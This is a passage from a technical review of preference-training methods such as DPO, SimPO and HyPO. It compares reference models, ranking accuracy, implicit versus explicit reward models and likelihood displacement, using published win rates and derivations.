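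Other methods drop the reference model in different ways. SLiC-HF and CPO use total log-probabilities, and RRHF and ORPO use averages. All four also reward a high probability for the preferred completion. The thresholds below apply to the part of each loss that compares the two completions, leaving out any constant weight on it. The win rates are the length-controlled ones on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, from Meng and colleagues:

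| Method | Comparison term | Correct order guaranteed when the term is low | Llama-3 8B Base | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$ | Reward, below log 2 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\delta-m)$ | Total probability, at most δ | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | Total probability, at most log 2 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| RRHF | $\max(0,-a)$ | Length-normalised, at zero | 12.1 | 31.3 |
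| ORPO | $-\log\sigma$ of the log-odds difference | Length-normalised, at most log 2 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta a-\gamma)$ | Length-normalised, at most $\log(1+e^\gamma)$ | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF and CPO have the most direct guarantee about the policy's own probabilities, yet they do much worse than DPO. RRHF and ORPO also do much worse than DPO, and the pattern holds for both Mistral models that Meng and colleagues tested. Removing the reference model therefore can't fully explain SimPO's success.

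The SimPO ablations support a length-based explanation of the low-λ runs, because SimPO without length normalisation is the λ = 0 loss with a target margin added. On Mistral 7B Base, SimPO had a win rate of 21.5 per cent. Setting the target margin to zero lowered it to 16.8 per cent, still above DPO's 15.1. Removing length normalisation lowered it to 11.9 per cent, and the model began to write long, repetitive answers. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability also rose to 0.82, and the model did poorly at learning pairs in which the preferred completion was shorter.

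In these experiments, a larger target margin improved the ranking of held-out pairs, but beyond a certain point it lowered the win rate. It also made the preferred completions less likely. A model can therefore get better at ranking completions while getting worse at writing them, even when the loss and the ranking test use the same score.

### Whether training stays stable without a reference model

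SimPO has no term that keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model it starts from. Meng and colleagues nevertheless found that the policy's KL divergence from that model stayed fairly small, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They observed no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that a SimPO model could, in principle, reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

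Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the reference-free loss from an RLHF objective that rewards the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its probability) instead of penalising KL divergence from a reference. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and the same steps that lead to DPO then give the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. SimPO adds length normalisation and the target margin, neither of which follows from the derivation.

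The λ-weighted loss lies between the two. Its ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\lambda}e^{r/\beta}$, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta(1-\lambda)H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 gradually trades closeness to the reference model for a wide spread of probability. Above 1, the objective penalises entropy.

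Çağatan and Akgün then tested the entropy version in online training, where the policy writes new summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model scores them. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters:

| Model | Entropy reward, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy reward, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷, better than the fine-tuned model |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised at 10⁻⁷ and at 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
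| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

"Over-optimised" means the policy raised its score from the reward model while its summaries got worse. With a KL penalty, the 2.8B model trained well at 10⁻⁶. The 1B model did about as well without the entropy reward, so that reward wasn't responsible for its successful run either.

The proposed explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, pushing it back, whereas an entropy reward grows when the policy gives its own outputs less probability, which can push it further away. Limiting the size of each update did not prevent the 2.8B model from collapsing. Reversing the sign of the entropy term prevented the collapse at 1B but not at 2.8B, so entropy is probably only part of the cause. Each configuration was run only once, so the middle-sized model may have been the least stable partly by chance.

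None of this shows that SimPO is unstable. Çağatan and Akgün regard SimPO as reliable in ordinary offline training, on a fixed set of pairs, and conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation there. They suggest that the reference model mainly supplies a moderate margin in DPO, as γ does in SimPO. As evidence, they plot the reference model's log-ratios, which stay in a narrow range during a DPO run. But these are batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs, and a pair stays in the wrong order because of a large error on that individual pair.

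They also propose that the reference model may set smaller margins for easy pairs and larger ones for hard pairs. If an easy pair is one that the reference model already ranks correctly, the opposite is true. To bring the DPO loss to log 2 or lower, the policy needs $m\ge-c$, which is 10 for an easy pair with $c=-10$ but −10 for a hard pair with $c=10$.

DPO can also be unstable. When Çağatan and Akgün tried to extend their work to Anthropic's dialogues, they could not reproduce the published DPO results. With TRL, DPO did not beat the fine-tuned model, and results varied a lot between runs. The λ experiment used the same family of models and a version of the same dataset, so small differences between its nine settings may not be reliable.

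### Using a stronger reference model

A stronger reference model changes only $c$, not the formulas for the DPO loss and its threshold. A loss of at most log 2 still guarantees the correct probability order only on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. With the SimPO version of Llama-3 as the reference, those pairs make up little more than half of the dataset.

When the policy and the reference model start out different, pairs no longer begin with equal gradient weights. Suppose the reference model is a copy of the policy that has already had preference training, and that this training raised its log-ratio on a pair by $g$. The new policy's reward margin on the pair then starts at $-\beta g$, and its gradient weight at $\beta\sigma(\beta g)$. With β = 0.1, a pair that the first run improved by 20 starts at 0.88β, and a pair that it made worse by 20 starts at 0.12β. The second run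 therefore gives more weight to the pairs that the first run learned. This is useful if the pairs it failed to learn were mislabelled, but it also gives less weight to correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn. Yuan and colleagues credit a method called Pre-DPO with developing this view of the reference model as a way to reweight the data.

Their own best results use such a reference. The full version of HyPO takes a SimPO-trained model of the same family as its reference and adds a target margin of 10 to $m$. The correct order then requires a loss of at most $-\log\sigma(\beta(\min(c,0)-10))$, or 1.313 at β = 0.1 when the reference model is wrong. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

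| | Llama-3 8B Base | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 34.7 | 49.5 |
| Without the target margin | 33.2 | 47.4 |
| Without the stronger reference model | 29.3 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 24.3 | 40.9 |

Removing the stronger reference model lowers HyPO's scores by 5.4 and 4.2 points, about half of its lead over DPO. The headline 41.2 per cent average relative improvement over DPO therefore comes from three changes and an extra training run. Yuan and colleagues report ranking accuracy only for the basic version, so it is unknown whether the stronger reference model improves ranking or only the generated answers.

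### Updating or combining reference models

Some methods update the reference model during training. In the simplest case, the developer periodically copies the current policy into the reference model and continues training on the same pairs. Each reset makes $c=-m$ and returns the loss to log 2 on every pair, whether or not the policy ranks it correctly. A low loss after that shows only that $m$ has grown since the last reset.

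Resets can still make a wrong order much easier to correct. Under ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, the loss on a pair with $c=50$ must fall to 0.0067 before the order is corrected. If training is instead split into five rounds that each raise $m$ by 10, with a reset between rounds, the loss never has to fall below 0.313. If gradient descent could adjust $m$ directly, the five rounds would take about one eleventh of the time, because the gradient weight recovers at each reset.

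In return, the policy loses its tie to the original model. If every round reached its ideal optimum on the true preference rates, then after $k$ rounds

$$m=-c+\frac{k}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round with β divided by $k$. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.8, one round cannot correct a pair with $c=30$, but three rounds bring $m$ to 11.6. With enough rounds, any majority overcomes any reference error, but a wrong label repeated in every round gains just as much influence.

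A developer can also combine several reference models. If the combination is a weighted average of their log-ratios, the DPO threshold holds with $\bar c=\sum_i w_ic_i$ in place of $c$. Two equally weighted models with $c=20$ and $c=-10$ give $\bar c=5$ and, at β = 0.1, a threshold of 0.474. Adding a model that ranks the pair correctly doesn't necessarily correct the combined ranking, since one very large error can outweigh several small correct margins. For example, nine models with $c=-10$ and one with $c=457.6$ average 36.8, so the combination ranks the pair incorrectly.

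RainbowPO, another DPO variant, mixes the usual reference model with an imaginary one whose log-ratio favors $y_w$ by the same margin μ on every pair. If the mixture averages the log-ratios, with weight ω on the imaginary model, then $\bar c=(1-\omega)c-\omega\mu$. The resulting loss gives the usual reference model a weight of $1-\omega$, as in the λ-weighted loss, and adds a fixed target margin, as in SimPO.

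Yuan and colleagues compared RainbowPO and TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, with the other methods. The figures are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-3 8B Base | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| RainbowPO | 28.4 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 46.7 |
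| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| Full HyPO | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

TR-DPO beats DPO for all four models, by between 1.4 and 7.5 points, so a moving reference model can help. It is unknown whether TR-DPO also ranks more pairs correctly, because the comparison includes no ranking accuracies for TR-DPO or RainbowPO. The absolute scores depend heavily on who ran the test. On Llama-3 8B Base, DPO scores 24.3 in this comparison and 18.2 in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, a gap as large as many of the differences between methods.

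### Training on fresh pairs from the current policy

Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and iterative or on-policy versions of DPO, in which the current policy writes new completions and a judge labels them. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to the policy's probabilities, the policy will initially rank about half of the new pairs incorrectly, however good it is, because the judge is as likely to prefer the less probable completion as the more probable one. The new pairs are still useful because they contain answers that the policy actually gives, so training can act on bad answers that users would often see.

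A disadvantage of sampling completions from the policy is that a rare good answer may never appear. Suppose the good answers to each prompt have a combined probability of one in a million under the policy. Five samples for each of 60,000 prompts make 300,000 completions, which would contain 0.3 good answers on average. Yet if 80 per cent of raters preferred a good answer to any other, the ideal DPO policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of giving one by $4^{10}$, and would therefore give one about half the time. The ideal policy can thus favour good answers even when the sampled data contain no examples of them. A fixed dataset written by people or by a stronger model can supply the missing examples, although the policy will probably rank many of them wrongly at first.

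Meng and colleagues came close to on-policy training in their Instruct experiments. They sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model and used the ones the judge PairRM ranked best and worst as the preference pair. They did not repeat this as the policy changed. Win rates were far higher than in the Base experiments, but the Instruct models were also much stronger to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

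Fresh samples do not make the reference model unnecessary either. In Çağatan and Akgün's online experiments, the policy trained on its own new outputs throughout, but the runs without a reference model still drifted and over-optimised.

### The price of a weaker tie to the reference model

One way to look for damage from weaker ties is to test abilities that preference training didn't target. Yuan and colleagues ran six such tests, and the average scores give little cause for concern. Full HyPO has a higher average than DPO for three of the four models and is half a point lower for the fourth. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is less favourable. These are the percentages of correct answers:

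| | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | Full HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3 8B Base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

On GSM8K, HyPO scores below DPO for three of the four models, by up to five points, although Yuan and colleagues write that it maintains or improves performance on all the tasks relative to the baselines. SimPO scores below DPO for the same three models. The drop is modest, and differences of one or two points may be noise, but we would expect a drop if the reference term helps a model retain what it learned before preference training.

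This downside is hard to weigh against the gain in ranking accuracy because the two results come from different versions of HyPO. The 4.5-point gain came from basic HyPO with β = 0.01, while the GSM8K scores came from the full version, which uses a different reference model and an added margin. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping the trained model very close to the reference model does little good when the reference is weak, since a smaller β improved the win rate for Mistral 7B Base despite a larger KL divergence. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, a stronger starting model, they found that a large β sometimes worked better.

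## Tests on preference pairs not used in training

A policy can reach a low training loss by learning what raters like or by memorising their labels, and only testing on new pairs can distinguish the two. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, left open how well a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar data compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward function. Later studies have mostly tested reward order on new pairs and have examined probability order less often, although the theory of the simplest case covers both.

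### How training affects an unseen pair

Suppose that every completion is a single token and that training changes only the model's last layer, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt, the probability of $t$ is proportional to $e^{u_t\cdot h(x)}$. The normalising constant cancels in the policy log-ratio, so

$$m=(u_{y_w}-u_{y_l})\cdot h(x).$$

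A gradient step on a training pair $(x',y_w',y_l')$ moves $u_{y_w'}$ towards $h(x')$ and $u_{y_l'}$ away from it, and leaves every other token's vector alone. If $r'$ is the training pair's reward margin and η the learning rate, the new pair's reward margin changes by

$$\Delta r=\eta\beta^2\,\sigma(-r')\;s\;h(x')\cdot h(x).$$

The number $s$ measures how much the completions in the two pairs overlap. It is 2 if the completions are the same, −2 if they are the same but the preference is reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. Im and Li (*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, 2024) derive this rule and use it to prove that DPO can generalise to new prompts. Razin, Lin and colleagues (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025) prove from the same dynamics that DPO cannot generalise to new completions.

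The second proof covers new pairs in which neither completion appeared in training. For these pairs, $s=0$ at every step, so the reward margin stays at zero however low the training loss gets, and the implicit reward model ties the two completions. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right, so the model's accuracy on these pairs is exactly 50 per cent.

A reward margin of zero means that $m=-c$, so the policy ranks each of these pairs as the reference model does. Training can therefore fit every pair in the dataset perfectly without correcting any of the reference model's errors on pairs with new completions.

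An explicit reward model behaves differently. It is usually a language model with one added vector $u$, and it scores a completion by $u\cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ represents the prompt and completion together. Because all completions share $u$, training on one completion has a similar effect on the scores of others with similar representations. Razin and colleagues prove that, after enough training, this model correctly ranks every new pair that the widest-margin separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.

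### A bound for new prompts with familiar answers

Im and Li consider the case where the prompts are new but the answers are familiar. Their running example comes from Anthropic's Persona dataset, in which a model must answer whether it would say a given statement. A model trained to be risk-averse should agree with "I prefer to play it safe" and disagree with a statement about enjoying big gambles.

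The theorem assumes $K$ such values. Each value has two clusters of prompts, one that fits it and one that opposes it. Each cluster contains $Q$ training prompts, which all have the same preferred answer and the same rejected answer. The centres of a value's two clusters are 2 units apart, and different values lie along perpendicular directions. The assumptions about noise and dimension together keep a typical prompt within about 0.07 units of its cluster's centre, so the clusters are well separated.

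Training stops early, when every training pair has a reward margin between 0.027 and 1.10. In terms of loss, that is between 0.680 and 0.288. The chance of a wrong reward order on a new pair from the same clusters is then at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values, this exceeds 1, and so gives no information, until $Q$ reaches about 730. It falls below 5 per cent at about 880, or 17,600 training pairs in all. Im and Li conclude that the number of samples per cluster needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of values.

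The theorem has a second condition that makes these figures too optimistic. The bound holds only with a probability of at least

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\big(\tfrac{a\sqrt Q}{5},\tfrac{Q^{3/4}}{256}\big)\Big),$$

where $a$ is an unspecified constant. With $K=10$, this expression is negative until $Q$ is at least about 160,000. In the simplified form that appears in the main text, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing at 880 samples per cluster. The paper has a more refined version in an appendix, and the logarithmic growth may well be right, but the specific sample sizes shouldn't guide anyone's data collection.

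The guarantee also covers only the reward order. Reward margins on training pairs are at most log 3 at the stopping point, so $m+c$ is at most 11 when β = 0.1. Any training pair with a reference log-ratio above 11 is therefore still in the wrong probability order at that point, even though the training set counts as correctly learned under the theorem.

Im and Li checked their assumptions on Llama 2 7B. After they subtracted a component common to all prompts, the representations of different personas were close to perpendicular, as the theory requires. They then trained all the model's parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, and reward margins on both training and test prompts grew more slowly with more personas. That fits the theory, but with 16 personas each one supplies only a sixteenth of the gradient, which would also explain the slower growth. The experiment tests the speed of learning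 more than the bound on errors.

The paper derives how the rewards change for completions of several tokens but proves no bound for that case. It is the case that matters most in practice, because users' prompts rarely have just two possible answers.

### Why paraphrases can reverse the order

Razin and colleagues tested longer answers on the Persona prompts. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they treated as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained four small models from the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families on these, once as implicit and once as explicit reward models, and then tested them on the same responses and on paraphrases:

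| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses, training prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Original responses, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased responses, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased responses, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2 per cent is much worse than the 50 per cent in the single-token theorem. The implicit reward model has learned to distinguish between the paraphrases, but it usually ranks them in the wrong order.

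The reversal happens because token probabilities must sum to 1, so training that changes one also changes others. In a hypothetical example, a response has begun in an agreeing tone, and the reference model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "concur" 0.2. Training raises "agree" to 0.8, and if the other words shrink in proportion, "concur" falls to 0.08. In a response that has begun in a disagreeing tone, the reference model gives "disagree" 0.5 and "dissent" 0.2. Training lowers "disagree" to 0.2, and "dissent" rises in proportion to 0.32. The implicit reward is now $\beta\log(0.08/0.2)=-0.92\beta$ for "concur" and $+0.47\beta$ for "dissent", so training towards agreement has given the paraphrased disagreement a higher reward than the paraphrased agreement.

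This does not affect single-token answers, because both completions follow the same prompt and share the same distribution, so what each loses to competing tokens cancels out. In the general formula, training on a token raises the reward of the same token in a similar context, but can lower the reward of a different token that would also have fit there.

The experiment is an extreme case because the training data contains only eight responses, so a model can fit every pair by learning a few words. That would be much harder with a dataset of thousands of different answers.

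### Implicit and explicit reward models on real data

The larger comparisons use the same starting model and the same training pairs for both kinds of reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between two models' answers). They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its training source and on five other datasets. Razin and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish.

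The table gives mean accuracies in per cent. The rows for Lin and colleagues average their nine combinations of model and training set.

| Study and training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, three datasets | Same source | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| | Other datasets | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| Razin and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
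| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Razin and colleagues, RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the explicit model had a consistent but small advantage on other datasets, winning more than 90 per cent of the comparisons. Scores on a new dataset fell by about 10 points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones, so most of the loss comes from the change of data and affects both kinds of model.

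The implicit reward model did better in some individual results. Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena ranked UltraFeedback and Nectar pairs about one point more accurately as an implicit reward model than as an explicit one. When it was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model was about five points worse on Nectar and on Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward loses the most accuracy when both the prompts and the responses differ greatly from the training data.

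The RewardMATH results are the best evidence for reliance on surface tokens. The explicit and implicit models both ranked held-out pairs almost perfectly. On mathematics problems from another source, the explicit model kept its accuracy, but the implicit model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

The UltraFeedback results support that explanation less clearly. Paraphrasing and translating the responses lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the gap narrowed. Razin and colleagues describe implicit reward models as less robust to such changes, but although these models ended up less accurate, their accuracy fell by less. They argue that ordinary test pairs already differ in wording from the training pairs, which would explain why the gap exists before any paraphrasing. However, an implicit model that relied mainly on English tokens should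 have lost far more accuracy when the responses were translated into French.

The two studies also disagree on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Lin and colleagues found implicit accuracies of 75 to 82 per cent, within three points of the explicit models, whereas the later study found a gap of more than ten points. After DPO, Mohri and Zhong's 2026 runs had reward accuracies of 71.6 and 76.6 per cent on the two halves of their UltraFeedback test set, closer to Lin and colleagues' figures. Smaller models or different training settings may have lowered the implicit scores in the later study.

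Neither explicit nor implicit reward models are reliably better on subjects missing from their training data, such as mathematics and code. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit models trained on UltraFeedback beat explicit ones by ten points on these subjects. But when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same dataset, the explicit version scored 83.0 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, and the implicit version 71.7. When they trained it on Chatbot Arena data instead, the implicit version scored higher, 73.6 per cent to 62.0.

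One rival explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, because they are easy to check but hard to find. After training, an implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B never generated a valid route, but it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3 per cent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit model.

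They also prove that this is possible in general. A policy can give every correct answer a reward at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in $10^{12}$ attempts, the policy's rewards can order every possible pair correctly while the policy still produces a correct answer only about twice in $10^8$ attempts.

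### Scoring new pairs with and without the reference model

The four DPO models in the *RM-Bench* comparison dropped 6 to 14 points when they were scored without the reference model. A simple calculation shows why such drops are likely on new pairs. Let $g=m+c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-ratio of a pair. Scoring with the reference model tests whether $g$ is positive, and scoring without it tests whether $g-c$ is positive. If $c$ varies much more than $g$ from pair to pair, $g-c$ mostly reflects the reference model.

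Suppose $g$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed, $g$ with a mean of 3.85 and a standard deviation of 10, and $c$ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. Then $g$ is positive for 65 per cent of pairs, but $g-c$ is positive for only 53 per cent. The policy has learned something that carries over to new pairs. This shows clearly in the reward order, but the reference model's preferences almost hide it in the probability order.

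Scoring also has to use the same reference model as training. A substitute whose log-ratio is $c'$ adds $c'-c$ to each pair's score. If training raised a pair's log-ratio by 6 and $c'$ is 8 lower than $c$, the pair counts as wrong even though training moved it in the right direction.

When Razin and colleagues left the reference model out of training as well, the implicit reward model still did worse than the explicit one, so the reference term did not explain the gap.

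Implicit rewards look better in benchmarks of released models. In *RM-Bench*, DPO models did better than reward models with a separate scoring layer. Lambert and colleagues also found that recent DPO models scored well on RewardBench, except on its section of older preference datasets. But these models learned from different data, so a better score may come from better training pairs. The controlled comparisons use the same training data, so they are a better guide to the method itself.

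High benchmark scores may not carry over to new prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing tests, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench.

### What a validation loss adds

Memorising labels lowers the training loss but not the validation loss, because the policy never trains on the validation labels. The validation loss therefore shows how much of what the policy learned applies to other pairs.

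The validation loss is a weak guarantee of correct ranking. If 80 per cent of raters agree on every pair, the lowest expected loss is 0.500. At that loss, the bound used for training pairs allows up to 72 per cent of validation pairs to have the wrong reward order, although the best possible policy would disagree with only 20 per cent of the labels. Measuring the reward accuracy directly is more informative and takes no extra computation.

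Both numbers apply only to pairs drawn in the same way as the validation set. In the Persona experiment, accuracy was 100 per cent on new prompts with the original responses, but paraphrases reversed the order. A validation set made by holding back some prompts would not have revealed this. A developer who expects users to see different wording needs validation pairs that include it.

When the reference model ranks a validation pair incorrectly, a low loss on that pair does not guarantee that the policy ranks it correctly, because the threshold in Theorem 4.1 applies to any pair, whether or not the policy trained on it.

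Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for one epoch and found that the test loss fell along with the training loss, but ranking accuracy made only a "modest gain". For Llama-3 8B models trained on UltraFeedback, Mohri and Zhong's reward accuracies on test pairs average about 74 per cent, while Yuan and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9 per cent on held-out pairs. The two teams used different versions of the model and different training settings, so the 18-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the two measures differ.

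## Tests on generated text: what a correct ranking predicts

Ranking accuracy compares two existing completions, but users read text that the model generates. A model can rank a pair correctly and never write either completion. If a policy gives $y_w$ a log-probability of −100 and $y_l$ one of −110, it ranks them correctly by a wide margin but would write $y_w$ only about once in $10^{43}$ attempts. Nearly everything it writes is neither $y_w$ nor $y_l$, and $m$ gives no direct information about that text.

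Chen and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case. A language model could learn to classify preference pairs with high ranking accuracy and still write badly. Researchers therefore have to measure how well ranking accuracy predicts the quality of generated answers.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during a DPO run

Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B during one epoch of DPO. For each checkpoint, they measured ranking accuracy and had AlpacaEval's GPT-4 annotator judge the model's answers to 500 training prompts. They plotted both results against how far the weights had moved from the reference model.

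While the model stayed close to the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so a developer who watched only the loss would have had no reason to stop training. Ranking accuracy and win rate diverged in a similar way in the runs with different reference weights.

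These checkpoints can't properly test the conjecture that pushing reward margins too far damages the model's writing. Within a single run, the weights move further from their starting values as training steps increase, so either the distance or the number of steps could be responsible for any damage.

The study covers one small model, one dataset and one automated judge. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are unreliable. Automated judges also have biases, so a change in answer length or format could account for part of the decline. The experiment shows that the two measures can diverge, but the point at which they do so in a larger model is unknown.

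### How the loss falls when both completions become less likely

One possible reason for worse text is that DPO can make the preferred completion itself less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so these two policies have the same loss at β = 0.1:

| | Log-probability of $y_w$ | Log-probability of $y_l$ | $m$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −95 | −5 | 0.693 |
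| Policy that lowers both | −120 | −150 | 30 | 0.030 |
| Policy that raises $y_w$ | −90 | −120 | 30 | 0.030 |

The threshold for this pair is 0.474, so both policies rank it correctly. But the policy in the second row is about 485 million ($e^{20}$) times less likely to write $y_w$ than the reference model.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the objective can improve regardless of the chosen response's probability, and that the logarithm favours changes to the rejected response. For example, lowering the probability of $y_l$ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to $m$ with a change of only 0.009. Raising the probability of $y_w$ from 0.01 to 0.1 also adds 2.3, but requires a change of 0.09, which is ten times as large.

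*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report that the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred completions fall. But in the runs plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of preferred completions rose slowly before declining, while that of dispreferred ones fell throughout.

Papers don't always measure a fall from the same starting point. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that DPO's implicit reward for preferred answers rose, then declined to about +2, while the reward for rejected answers dropped to −25. Rejected answers therefore accounted for almost all of the margin of 27. Because the reward for preferred answers was still positive, they remained more likely than under the reference model, so their fall was from an earlier peak and not from the reference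 level.

### Where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of preferred completions is lower after training than before, even though the loss has fallen. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

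Their simplest experiment used the agree-or-disagree prompts of the Persona dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
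|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

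The size of a drop in probability is a poor guide to the harm. In Llama's drop from 0.99 to 0.03, the lost probability went mostly to other spellings of the same answer, whereas in Gemma's much smaller drop, from 0.65 to 0.44, it went to the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues attribute the reversals to changes in the prompt's hidden vector $h(x)$, whose dot product with each token's output vector $u_t$ gives that token's score. A DPO step moves $h(x)$ in the direction of $u_{y_w}-u_{y_l}$, which raises the scores of other tokens whose output vectors point the same way.

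Suppose the output vectors differ mainly in one coordinate that represents agreement, with "Yes" at 10, "No" at −10 and "Never" at −15. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector by a multiple of $-10-(-15)=5$, towards agreement. In the same units, the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by +50, −50 and −75 respectively. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The step also adjusts the output vectors, which helps "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger.

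Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training pairs, or multi-token answers. None of these is necessary, because in this experiment displacement occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair with single-token answers. It also occurred in models without initial fine-tuning.

### Longer answers and the refusal experiment

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates how strongly training on a pair will displace its preferred completion. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of $y_w$ and $y_l$. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

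$$H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely trainable and sets many coefficients to one, because most are positive in practice. The score is therefore an approximation, but computing it takes only one pass over the data.

To test it, they trained models on separate subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with CHES scores ranging from low to high. Preferred completions lost more log-probability on subsets with higher scores and gained log-probability on the subsets with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one completion into the other, did not predict the losses.

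Pairs with high CHES scores often have a rejected answer that is longer than the preferred one. The difference in length makes these pairs easy for the reference model to rank correctly, so the pairs that start in the right order may be the ones whose preferred answers lose the most probability during training.

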